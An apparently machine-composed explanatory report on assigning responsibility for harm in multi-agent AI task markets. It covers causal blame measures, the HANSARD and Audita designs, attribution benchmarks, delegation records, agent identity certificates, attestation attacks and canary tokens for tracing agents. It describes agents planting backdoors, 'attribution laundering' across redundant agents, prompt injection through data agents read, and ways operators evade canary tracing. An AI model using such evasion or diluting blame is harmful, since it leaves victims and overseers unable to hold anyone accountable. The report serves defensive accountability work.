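If the investigator withdraws the second reviewer's order, the payment depends on the first reviewer's order. The reverse is also true, so both orders are causes.

The clause about restoring steps matters when an order arrives too late. Suppose the first order releases the payment, so the second has nothing left to release. To test the second order, the investigator withdraws the first and restores the fact that the second released nothing. The market then pays nobody, so the second order fails the test. But the investigator can do this only if the log shows which order triggered the payment. If it shows only that the reviewers sent two orders, both look like causes.

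### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern also grade causes. An action's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the action decisive. Each reviewer needs one change, the withdrawal of the other's order, so each has a degree of 1/2. In an 11–0 vote, five of the other voters would have to switch sides before one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

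The six voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 6 and the eleven voters' to 11/6, rather than to 1, so the market could not use them directly as shares of a compensation bill.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which also depends on what the agent knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Neither measure depends on intentions, so neither would distinguish a bribed reviewer from a careless one in the market.

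### Two designs for investigating agents

*HANSARD* and *Audita*, both from August 2026, apply this theory to AI agents. They differ in who records the evidence. In HANSARD, separate programs record activity at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and delegations. These programs keep their signing keys in protected hardware and number their entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. In Audita, agents sign their own messages and state the effect they intend each one to have. A recorder with several copies then seals the messages into a log. Audita discards any order whose effect never reached the outcome, such as the late payment order, before it grades the rest.

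Both designs use a later version of Halpern's definition, in which the investigator may hold other facts at their actual values but may not change them. Removing either reviewer's order makes no difference if the other stays in place, so neither order is a cause alone. Audita treats the two orders together as the cause. It divides 1 by the total number of events in the cause and facts held fixed, which again gives each reviewer 1/2.

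Sardianos and colleagues argue that the 1/(k + 1) formula doesn't apply to this version, because k counts changed facts and none were changed. HANSARD instead counts the agents whose inaction the investigator had to hold fixed. If only one reviewer had ordered the payment, but a standby reviewer would otherwise have stepped in, that count would be 1.

HANSARD also reports two measures for the group. The Shapley value averages how much harm each agent's removal averts over every order in which an investigator could remove the agents. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these values add up to the total harm that removing everyone would avert. The synergy residual compares that total with the harm averted by removing agents one at a time:

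residual = (averted by removing all − sum averted by removing each alone) / averted by removing all

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Synergy residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two payment orders, either one enough | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1 |
| Two payment orders, both needed | 1 each | 1/2 each | −1 |
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 each | 1/11 each | 1 |

The Shapley value is the same whether the market needs one order or two, but the other measures differ between the two cases. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study in which no formal measure consistently matched human judgments, and they leave the final verdict to people.

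### Protection against false blame

Audita holds an agent culpable only if it breached a registered duty. This rule matters because a dishonest agent can make an honest one a genuine cause of harm. Suppose a dishonest agent publishes customers' data only if an honest reviewer approves an unrelated delivery. The reviewer approves it, and the data is leaked. The leak would not have happened without the approval, and every signature in the log is valid.

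Du and Chen prove that such a scheme cannot make a rule-following agent culpable. Their theorem covers duties that an auditor can check from the agent's own signed messages and the inputs it acted on. Audita finds an agent culpable only if the agent's own recorded conduct breached such a duty, even if other agents conspired against it or tampered with the record. In 600 simulated attacks, the attackers always made their victim a full cause of the harm, but Audita never found the victim culpable.

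The theorem assumes that investigators can replay the agents exactly, that agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. It also does not protect an instance from a copy that misuses the key they share.

The guarantee also follows largely from how Audita defines culpability, so much of the dispute becomes about which duties to choose. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the culpability finding changed in 69.8% of cases. They also prove that if agents can make honest mistakes, no standard of this kind can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. For example, a reviewer that ran every required scan but still missed A17's backdoor would not be found culpable.

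### How far Audita has been tested

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models that solved school math problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers and a verifier. The researchers introduced faults into some runs and measured each method's error, the distance between its responsibility scores and the correct ones. Audita's error was 0.159 without access to the right answers, compared with 0.589 for an AI judge that read the whole log and 0.223 for Shapley values. With the smallest model, however, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita, at 0.041 versus 0.111.

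The "correct" scores came from the same theory of responsibility that Audita implements, so the test favors Audita. Still, the test exposed a weakness in naming a single culprit. In 138 of the 145 harmful incidents, a solver made the error and the aggregator failed in its duty to catch it.

The second test used a simulated robot facility, with incidents modeled on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita's error was 0 on all five types of incident, while the AI judges averaged 0.30 to 0.34. This mainly confirms that the software calculates what the theory prescribes. The results on 300 accidents that were nobody's fault are more informative. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, but the AI judges named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE".

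Du and Chen acknowledge that their evidence is simulated and that they have not tested Audita on physical robots or production systems. Audita's exact calculation also takes twice as long with each additional suspect. It can handle about eight suspects in one second, so 20 would take over an hour and 30 about seven weeks. The market would first have to narrow down its 1,000 agents by other means. HANSARD is only a design, and Sardianos and colleagues report no experiments.

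### Blame spread across redundant agents

An operator can exploit the weakness of the but-for test by spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them would not prevent the harm. Sardianos and colleagues call this "attribution laundering". If ten agents each send an order sufficient to release a payment, each agent's degree of responsibility is only 1/10. HANSARD's synergy residual would be 1, which means the group produced the harm even though no member was decisive.

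Engineers routinely add backup agents so that a service keeps running when one agent fails. These backups also produce a high residual, so a high residual is not evidence of bad intent. Sardianos and colleagues have not established what value should raise an alarm, or how the residual behaves when only some agents are redundant.

Grouping the agents by operator can remove the difficulty. If one operator runs all ten, removing that operator prevents the payment, so the operator's degree of responsibility is 1. Audita already combines messages by the same author, so an agent cannot lower its score by splitting one act into many messages. But if the ten agents use ten unrelated keys, the market must link those keys to the same operator before it can group the agents.

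### Benchmarks for finding the agent and the step

Research on AI failure attribution mostly tackles the narrower problem of identifying a single agent and a single step responsible for a failure, as in the Who&When benchmark. The benchmark, described in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025), contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

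The label goes to the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming the agents then acted correctly. In the payment example, only the reviewer that sent the first order would be labeled. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the benchmark's logs, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error but was not labeled the culprit.

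Newer methods reorganize the log to make the error easier to trace. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has a model map how each agent's work influenced later steps, then follow the map back to the error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how errors spread and has a model judge whether correcting each suspect step would have prevented the failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses records of handoffs to select the steps for a model to examine.

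| Test | Model | Right agent | Exact step | Model saw the task's correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best original results (Zhang and colleagues) | Several | 53.5% | 14.2% | In half the tests |
| Who&When, automatically designed teams (Bakish and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | No |
| Who&When, hand-designed team (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | No |
| Who&When, all logs (Luo and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% | Yes |
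| LongRCA, logs averaging 156 steps (Luo and colleagues) | GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% | No |

The scores have risen considerably since 2025, but even the best methods identify the wrong agent in about a quarter of cases. They are less accurate on long logs, which are more like the ones the market would have to investigate.

Some tests with planted errors give much higher scores than tests on natural failures. In Who&When Pro, researchers inserted one error into each successful run to make it fail. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program that found the exact step where the error occurred in 90.9% of these cases, but in only 27.1% of a set of natural failures.

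Xu and Gao (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple word-based classifier found 95% to 100% of the planted errors by scoring each step without checking it against the rest of the run. In one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on those runs scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, these models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while the accuracy of models without that training fell by at most 9. Auditors trained on planted backdoors could likewise learn to recognize the planting, so the market should also test them on real cases.

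More complete logs may also help. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% on another benchmark when the logs included each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Without the inputs, an investigator cannot tell whether an agent misread its instructions or followed bad ones.

### How the delegation chain is lost

Agents often receive those instructions from other agents. Suppose A17's operator tells it to build the login module and to add no access beyond what the buyer specified. A17 hires a subagent to write the password check but doesn't pass on the restriction. The subagent hires another, tells it to make sure support staff can always log in, and gets back code with a second password.

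The market can lose this chain in several ways. If the subagents use A17's key, the log shows only A17. If they use their own keys but their records don't refer to the task that led to their work, the jobs look unrelated. The chain can also break where work passes from one company's agents to another's, because each company keeps its own records. Sardianos and colleagues report that no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authority back to the person or organization it acts for. MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in audit function. A2A, a common protocol for connecting agents to each other, provides only an identifier for matching related messages.

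To preserve the chain of handoffs, someone has to record each one when it happens, including its sender, recipient, instructions, limits, and a reference to the handoff that authorized it.

| Handoff | From | To | Instructions and limits | Authorized by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Operator | A17 | Build the login module; add no access beyond the specification | – |
| D2 | A17 | First subagent | Write the password check | D1 |
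| D3 | First subagent | Second subagent | Make sure support staff can always log in | D2 |

These records show that A17 dropped the restriction at D2 and that the first subagent introduced the extra access at D3. Without the last column, the market could not trace the second subagent's code back to the operator's original instruction. The market should store the exact wording, because a summary could hide that the restriction was missing. Signed delegation certificates can also prove that each sender had the authority it passed on.

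An intact chain does not automatically make everyone in it culpable. Audita marks an agent that faithfully passed on an instruction as a "conduit" to distinguish it from the agent that originated it. HANSARD traces accountability up the chain to the people behind the agents and gives more weight to those who could have foreseen the harm or stepped in.

The operator should not be the only party that keeps D1, because the operator could later add the restriction and claim that A17 had ignored it. HANSARD allows investigators to name a responsible person or organization only if independent recorders in different organizations support the finding. The vendor could be the second recorder for D1 if the operator's instruction reached A17 through the vendor's model.

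## Binding an agent to a key, a model and an operator

A delegation record identifies its sender and recipient by their keys. A valid signature on handoff D1 shows that someone used the operator's private key, but not who the operator is, since anyone can create a key, as the agents in the July attack did. To trace a key to someone it can question or sue, the market needs identity bindings, which are verifiable links between the key and something else, such as a model or a company. A binding is usually a certificate, a statement signed by a party the market already trusts.

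### What a key can be bound to

| Link | Who can vouch for it | What they check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key to instance | The machine or platform running the agent | Only this running copy can use the key | Someone copies the key along with the agent |
| Key to model and software | The machine, preferably through a security chip | Hashes of the model, program and instructions | The machine reports false hashes |
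| Key to vendor account | The vendor | The agent that holds the key makes its model calls through this account | Several people share the account, or a thief uses it |
| Key to operator | A certificate authority, or the market at registration | The operator controls the key and answers for its use | The authority checks carelessly, or the operator lends out the key |
| Operator to legal person | A bank, company register or identity-checking service | Passports or company records | The documents are forged or name a front |

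Each link needs its own evidence. For example, a bank may know exactly who owns a company without knowing whether A17's key belongs to that company.

People often confuse the first two links. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that participants at IETF 127, the November 2026 meeting of the internet standards body, discussed how loosely existing standards distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it. If 300 honest agents run the same program as A17, a certificate for the program covers all 301 agents.

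The link to a vendor account is weaker than it looks. Software usually identifies itself to a vendor with an API key, a secret string that works like a password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such keys do not prove identity, because anyone who obtains one can use it. The market also has only A17's public key and the vendor has only the API key, so nothing connects the two unless the vendor keeps or signs a record of the link.

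Under the A2A protocol, an agent publishes a "card" stating what it can do and who operates it, but the card is not a certificate. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that no third party confirms where the model came from or how it behaves, so a malicious operator can publish any card it likes.

To link an agent to a person, *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) proposes combining fresh biometric data, such as a face scan, with the agent's identifier and the limits of its task. Only the same person's biometric data can later recover the identifier and limits. This could show that a particular person approved A17's task, but that person might be an employee or someone paid to provide the scan.

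### One request from A17

Suppose A17's operator registers with the market as operator 52 and proves that it controls a toy RSA key with the public numbers 55 and 3. On March 2, the operator signs a delegation certificate for A17, whose public key is still 33 and 3.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent's public key | 33 and 3 |
| Operator | 52 |
| Scope | Deliver code for job 4471; spend at most $50; may hire subagents |
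| Valid | March 2 to March 9 |
| Where to check for revocation | The market's list of withdrawn certificates |
| Operator's signature | 7 |

On March 5, A17 asks to upload the login module and attaches the certificate. The market's software makes five checks.

1. **The certificate's signature.** The certificate's hash is 13. The software raises the signature, 7, to the power 3, which gives 343, and divides by 55. The remainder is 13, so operator 52's key signed this certificate.
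2. **The request's signature.** The request's hash is 5 and A17's signature on it is 14. Raising 14 to the power 3 gives 2,744, which leaves 5 after division by 33. A17's key therefore signed the request. Without this check, anyone who had seen the certificate could attach it to a request of their own.
3. **Scope.** The upload belongs to job 4471. A request to spend $80 would fail here.
4. **Expiry.** March 5 falls within the certificate's dates.
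5. **Revocation.** The certificate is not on the list of withdrawn certificates.

The operator's signature has to cover every field of the certificate. In a prototype by Nguyen and Husain, the signature did not cover the expiry date, so someone able to alter a certificate could have set a later date without invalidating the signature.

The module passes all five checks despite its backdoor, because none of them examines the code. The certificate becomes useful three weeks later, when the market can use it to link the delivery to operator 52 even though A17 is gone. The operator may reply that a thief was using A17's key on March 5. To judge that claim, the market needs the certificate and the revocation list as they stood on March 5, preferably in a tamper-evident log. If the operator first reports the theft on March 26, after the buyer complains, the report deserves much less weight than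 one made on March 4.

Revocation also takes time to reach everyone. If the market's software downloads the revocation list once an hour, a thief may be able to use a stolen key for up to an hour after the operator reports the theft. Certificates that expire quickly reduce the need for such lists. If each of the market's 1,000 agents needed a new certificate every 15 minutes, operators would issue 96,000 a day, or about one per second, which a computer can easily handle. But an operator that automates renewal still has to notice the theft before it can stop renewing the certificate.

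### Copies, replacements, subagents and theft

Suppose someone copies A17 to another machine, including its private key, and the copy writes the backdoor. As *AI Identity* explains, copies of a model, a software package or an API key are cryptographically indistinguishable. The certificate therefore leads to A17's operator whether the operator or an intruder made the copy, but the operator doesn't control an intruder's copy. The market can sometimes detect the copying by requiring A17 to number its requests. Two copies that don't coordinate will eventually sign different requests with the same number, which proves that the key was misused but not which copy is the original.

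If the operator replaces A17's model and keeps the key, every check on the certificate still passes. Nguyen and Husain simulated a secret replacement and found that their defenses stopped it only when they compared the running model with the approved one. The substitute, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the job, so its behavior gave no sign of the change.

When A17 hires a subagent, it can issue a second certificate for the subagent's key instead of sharing its own key. This certificate might allow the subagent to write the password check and spend up to $20. The market checks the chain from operator 52 to A17 to the subagent, and confirms that each certificate grants no more than the one above it. A certificate that let the subagent spend $80 would fail this check because A17 may spend only $50.

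*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic methods that enforce this narrowing. These methods would also have kept A17 from dropping the restriction on extra access at D2, provided the operator had put the restriction in a field that carries over automatically. Somebody would still have had to judge whether the code obeyed the restriction. *AIP* (2026) reports that neither MCP nor A2A verifies a delegating agent's authority or limits what that agent passes on.

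Revoking a chain can affect other work, but VERA, a design covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, would remove only the authority that came through A17. If the subagent also had a separate certificate from an honest agent, that certificate would stay in force.

A stolen key causes the most trouble because the checks pass but identify the wrong party. Every request the thief signs appears to come from operator 52. The vendor's records may help the operator defend itself, since a thief who runs another model leaves no matching calls on the operator's account. But a dishonest operator could also keep matching calls off that account by using a different one for the backdoor.

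| Case | Key to instance | Key to model | Key to vendor account | Key to operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies A17 with its key | Fails | Holds until someone changes the copy | Holds if the copy uses the same account | Holds only if the operator controls the copy |
| The operator replaces the model | Holds | Fails | Holds if the new model uses the same account | Holds |
| A17 hires a subagent with its own key | Holds for A17 | Holds for A17; the subagent needs its own evidence | Holds for A17; the subagent may use another account | Holds through the chain of certificates |
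| A thief uses A17's key elsewhere | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The link between operator 52 and its legal owner remains intact in all four cases, and after a theft it makes it easier to accuse the wrong person.

### Hardware keys and attestation

A security chip can make an agent's private key harder to copy or steal. The chip creates the key internally, signs data on request and has no command for releasing the key. Someone who copied A17's files would get a program that could sign as A17 only by sending requests to the original chip. An intruder on the original machine could also use the chip, but only until the operator disconnected them, whereas a thief who has an ordinary key can keep using it until everyone stops accepting it.

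Similar hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software is running. The market sends a random number, and the hardware signs it together with hashes of the software it measured, using a key certified by the manufacturer. The market then compares the hashes with an approved list. Because the number is new each time, A17 cannot reuse an attestation from before its operator changed the software.

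An attestation covers only what the hardware can measure. If A17 calls a hosted model, the operator's machine can attest to the harness, but only the vendor can attest to the model that answers. Even an unmodified, approved harness may pass on a malicious instruction from a web page.

The hardware is also open to attack. In October 2025, academic researchers published WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks on the secure areas of common server processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, the researchers observed the traffic between a processor and its memory and recovered the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with those keys can produce a valid-looking attestation for software that is not running in the secure area.

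Both attacks require physical access to the machine, which chipmakers generally exclude from their security guarantees. This exclusion matters less against a remote thief, but A17's operator may keep the machine in its own office. The market could require agents to run in a cloud company's data center, out of their operators' physical reach, but it would then have to trust the cloud company and exclude people who run agents at home.

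Several proposals combine hardware with human approval. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes credentials that work only while a verified user is present at the machine, and a draft that ties an agent's identity to attested records of its model and policy. The paper itself proposes a single credential that links an agent's key to attested hardware and to a task that a person approved with a passkey, a login key stored on their device. It found no existing product that does this.

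### Agent Trust Infrastructure

In late 2026, Nguyen and Husain combined several of these bindings in their Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI) and tested them against attacks. Each organization runs its own certificate authority, and partners exchange the authorities' public keys, so they need no common authority. Each certificate contains the agent's identifier (a hash of its public key), organization, role, issuer, validity period and signature. A checkpoint outside the model verifies the certificate, compares the running model, tools and instructions with the approved versions, and checks each tool call against a few rules.

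The researchers simulated a federation of eight organizations and ran most of the 14 attacks 75 times each, across five models. The table shows selected results.

| Attack | Stopped without the relevant check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no key | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from an unrecognized authority | 56% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Replaced model | 0% | 100% |
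| Altered system instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Malicious instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% (no check targets this) |
| Two offices' private data combined in one request | 31% | 32% (logged for review only) |

Overall, ATI raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, but the researchers inferred some of the results for the three attacks added later instead of measuring them. On the other 11 attacks, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with ATI (92%) as without it (91%).

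The perfect scores are unsurprising because a program that compares two hashes should always notice a difference. The low scores without checks also come from old models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and current models might refuse more of the attacks unaided. The rows where ATI made no difference are more useful to the market, since a validly certified A17 that reads a malicious web page would be about as vulnerable as before.

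The experiment did not test the hardest threats to attribution. In the attack called "stolen certificate", the attacker presented a certificate from an unrecognized authority rather than A17's real certificate and private key. Nguyen and Husain state that ATI cannot independently detect a stolen private key. They tested revocation only for a whole organization. The prototype has no security hardware, so a dishonest host can report the approved model while running another.

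ATI also assumes that an organization's authority certifies its own agents honestly. If A17's operator runs that authority, it can certify any number of agents, and the certificates show only that those agents belong to the operator. The certificates would still be enough to identify the seller of the backdoor if the market had verified the operator when it joined the federation.

### Proposals and standards in late 2026

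Researchers proposed the main ideas before the standards bodies took them up. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggested that each instance, such as a single chat session, could have an identifier that others could use to look up information about it. An investigator could use it to find out whom to contact after an incident. South, Marro and colleagues added delegated authority in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). According to Nguyen and Husain's summary, the proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems behind app permissions and shared logins, so that a user can give an agent limited authority and withdraw it later.

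Websites already have a simpler tool, Web Bot Auth. A bot signs part of each web request, and the website checks the signature against a published key. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that bot-detection companies have begun to support it. The signature can show which company's agent service sent a request, but the website would still have to ask that company to identify the customer behind the request.

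The IETF is working on several of the missing pieces:

- **Keys for running software.** A working group called WIMSE has a draft on binding a program's identity to a key. In July 2026, according to the IETF's meeting notes, it was in the group's final review, and its editors aimed to finish before the November meeting.
- **Delegated authority.** The OAuth group held meetings in September 2026 on whether its assumptions still suit software that acts with little human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that the group has not adopted every proposal it discusses.
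- **Requests between organizations.** *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual draft, addresses the case in which one organization has to judge authority issued by another, often with no prior agreement between them.
- **Audit records.** Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session on tracing agents' delegations and actions. The IETF declined the request in July, but a session took place at IETF 127.

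The AUDIT session was a preliminary discussion, not a meeting of an established working group. The IETF agenda allotted half an hour to debate the scope and a possible charter, and excluded presentations of specific solutions. The architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz drafted for this work takes identity from WIMSE and OAuth and makes attestation optional. It could therefore preserve a well-supported link between A17 and its operator but would not create one.

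NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked whether agents' identities should be tied to particular hardware, software or organizations, and how anyone could enforce this. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description. By November, NIST had published a summary of the comments but had yet to draft a description of the project, as NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the US administration's name for AI.)

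### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented policy of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Only seven published stable software names and network addresses that a website could use to recognize them. Six used names like those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, which made them look like human visitors. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

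These figures count products, so they don't show what share of agent traffic is identifiable. One widely used agent that signs its requests could account for more traffic than several that don't. The figures also describe the agents of 2025 and rely heavily on public documentation. More agents may sign requests now, but only one of the 30 in the index offered websites the kind of proof that the market would want from A17.

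### Agents with no issuer

Even a finished standard would not settle who should issue the certificates. Reid and colleagues describe open environments as having no central governing authority and count identity standards for agents among the missing infrastructure. If A17's operator runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the operator can issue A17's certificate, but a stranger has no reason to believe it.

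*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a consultancy's briefing for public services and businesses, recommends that a service check who runs an agent and what its user allowed before admitting it. The service should then apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the user before anything irreversible. It should refuse any agent that declares itself but has no valid signature.

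The task market could do this without a universal issuer. It could accept certificates from a few authorities it considers careful, or check operators itself, and refuse to pay anyone else. Or it could let uncertified agents do low-risk jobs, such as formatting a spreadsheet, and reserve login modules for agents with verified operators. A17's operator would then have to identify itself, corrupt an issuer or use someone else's credentials to get the job.

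This answers the objection for services that control something agents want. It does not help the maintainer of a public website who never agreed to deal with A17, and a strict market may lose honest agents to a competitor that does not require credentials. Loosemore also acknowledges that an agent working through its user's browser may look exactly like the user. For such cases he recommends limiting the actions themselves, since a service cannot demand a credential from an agent it takes for a person.

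## Tracing an agent that does not identify itself

Suppose the market had accepted A17 without a certificate. The buyer and the market can see what A17 did, but they can't tell from the module or the messages which vendor account A17 used. The vendor can see which account asked its model for a login module, but not where the code went or that it harmed a shop. Evidence was similarly split in the Hugging Face attack, which delayed linking the attack to OpenAI.

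Legal powers alone are not enough to trace the agent. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires an agency's request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which a victim cannot do. The shop could sue instead, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, IP address, street address or phone number alone.

Distinctive text can sometimes identify an account. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, discusses the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for user data. The administrator of several child-abuse sites had described his ChatGPT use to an undercover investigator, including specific prompts and responses. Investigators asked OpenAI to identify the account that contained them, and it apparently complied. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely because the responses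 were long and specific.

That suspect volunteered the text. In the method that Chocron and colleagues propose, the investigator supplies it.

### Planting a canary

A canary is a distinctive signal that an investigator places in what an agent reads, in order to find it later in a vendor's records. An agent that uses a hosted model normally has to send the vendor what it reads, or the model cannot respond to it. If A17 were still active, the market could trace it in four steps:

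1. The staff send A17 a follow-up question about the module that contains a made-up case number.
2. They note when A17 received it, say 14:05, and choose a search window from 14:00 to 14:10 to allow for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. They ask each participating vendor to search the sessions active in that window. A session is one conversation or one run of an agent. The vendor does the search itself, so the market sees nothing from unrelated sessions.
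4. The vendor ranks the matching sessions. It can then warn or suspend an account itself, or pass the result on for investigation or legal process.

Some agents do not accept messages. To trace one, the investigator has to plant canaries in advance where the agent is likely to go, such as in a file or on a web page, with an alarm that records when something reads them. If the investigator guesses the wrong place, the agent never reads the canary and the investigator learns nothing, but the mistake does not incriminate anyone else.

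A17 has already left, so the market cannot plant a new canary. But any long passage that is unique within the search window can serve as one, and the buyer's specification might qualify. The search would work only if the vendor had kept its records, and it would also match every other agent that considered the job. The market could avoid these extra matches in future by giving each agent a slightly different version of the specification.

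Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, used this idea on live systems. Their 20 websites showed each visiting scraper (a program that collects web pages) different details, such as a different hometown for the same person. They then asked 18 commercial chatbots about the sites, and the answers revealed which scrapers supplied which chatbots. The method required no help from vendors, but it identifies only the product, not a user's account.

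Seiden and colleagues also found that chatbots can repeat content that they or a search engine stored earlier. A canary on a public page might therefore reach a vendor's records after the search window has closed, or appear in the session of someone who never visited the page.

### Exact text and meaning

An exact-text canary is a specific string, such as a filename, a case number or a random identifier. A standard random identifier has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so a coincidental match is practically impossible. When nobody filtered the agent's input in Chocron and colleagues' tests, a simple search found every code they had placed in conversations and server responses.

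Ordinary processing can still destroy the string. A voice agent may mishear a case number, and a browsing agent may summarize a page before its main model reads it. Even when a language model extracted the text from web pages first, the eight most durable of 30 types of code got through more than 60% of the time. Chocron and colleagues do not rely on exact text when an operator is trying to hide.

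For those operators, they use semantic canaries, which are properties that can survive a change of wording, such as a customer's habit of asking rhetorical questions or a web page's resemblance to a charity's. The vendor detects them with a small trained classifier. Each property also occurs in many innocent sessions, so only a combination of properties can identify a particular session.

The investigator starts with a list of *n* properties, secretly draws *k* of them at random and plants those. The vendor reports a match if it detects at least *m* of the *k*. If it detects each property with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a match is

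P = Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k−j), summed from j = m to k

C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* properties from *k*. Suppose the market plants five properties and requires at least three to match. If the vendor detects each planted property 85% of the time, it finds the right session 97% of the time. If each property appears by chance in 10% of other sessions, about 0.9% of those sessions match. Requiring all five would almost eliminate false matches, but the vendor would find the right session only 44% of the time.

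The draw is secret, so an operator who knows the full list does not know which properties were drawn. With 30 properties on the list, the operator would have to suppress 28 to be certain of avoiding a match. Investigators have to measure the false-match rate instead of calculating it, because real properties are not independent. For example, a page that reads like a government site probably also has many menus.

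### Tests on conversations, web pages and hacking agents

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. For conversations, a small language model wrote 200,000 synthetic exchanges of 12 messages each, and the list contained 30 habits of speech. For the web, they planted properties in 10,000 real pages and measured false matches on about 200,000 unmarked pages. In the cyber setting, an agent tried to break into 15 purpose-built practice websites. The web and cyber settings both used a list of 28 page properties.

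The table gives the results with five planted properties.

| Setting | Matches required | Found, no evasion | Found, operator evades without knowing the list | Found, operator knows the list | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The web result looks robust, but more than one in ten unmarked pages also matched. Requiring all five properties cut false matches to 2.0% but also lowered recovery to 86.3%. In conversations, an operator who knew the list could usually avoid detection. Chocron and colleagues suggest that detection is more robust on web pages because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and body text, while a short message may show a property only once.

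The same small model wrote the conversations and inserted the canaries, so the false-match rate might be quite different for messages from real people. In the cyber setting, 96.4% appears to mean 27 of 28 sessions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 99%. The false-match rate in that setting comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, and the researchers chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing the results. The marked web and cyber examples were also longer than the unmarked ones. Without tests on texts of equal length, some of the apparent success could come from the detector having more text to work with.

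### Does evasion make an agent less useful?

Chocron and colleagues try to build canaries from information the agent needs for its task. They argue that an agent that removes the canaries to avoid being traced would also damage its own work.

The evidence for this is mixed. In conversations with nine planted properties, an operator who knew the list reduced recovery from 100% to 84.7%, and the altered messages lost 28% of their names and 27% of their numbers. But the researchers did not measure this loss in the five-property test, where evasion worked far better. They also did not measure whether the agent failed at its task. Many of the conversational properties are stylistic, such as rhetorical questions, and an agent seems unlikely to need them.

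The cyber tests did measure task success. Evasion reduced the share of challenges solved from 39% to 17% with six planted properties, and from 31% to 9% with seven. With five, the agent did slightly better under evasion, at 25% compared with 21%, but this was a difference of only one session in 28. Even without evasion, planting the canaries changed the success rate, from 46% on unmarked sites to between 21% and 50%. The larger differences suggest that evasion does make the agent less successful, but the samples are too small to estimate by how much.

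The strongest support comes from the case of an operator who refuses any interaction that could contain enough canaries to produce a match. This operator would have had to discard 84% of ordinary conversations or 46% of ordinary web pages, at settings where about 0.2% of unmarked sessions falsely matched. Losses that large would ruin a customer-service agent, but a scammer who can contact thousands of people cheaply might accept them.

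### One true session among 200 false ones

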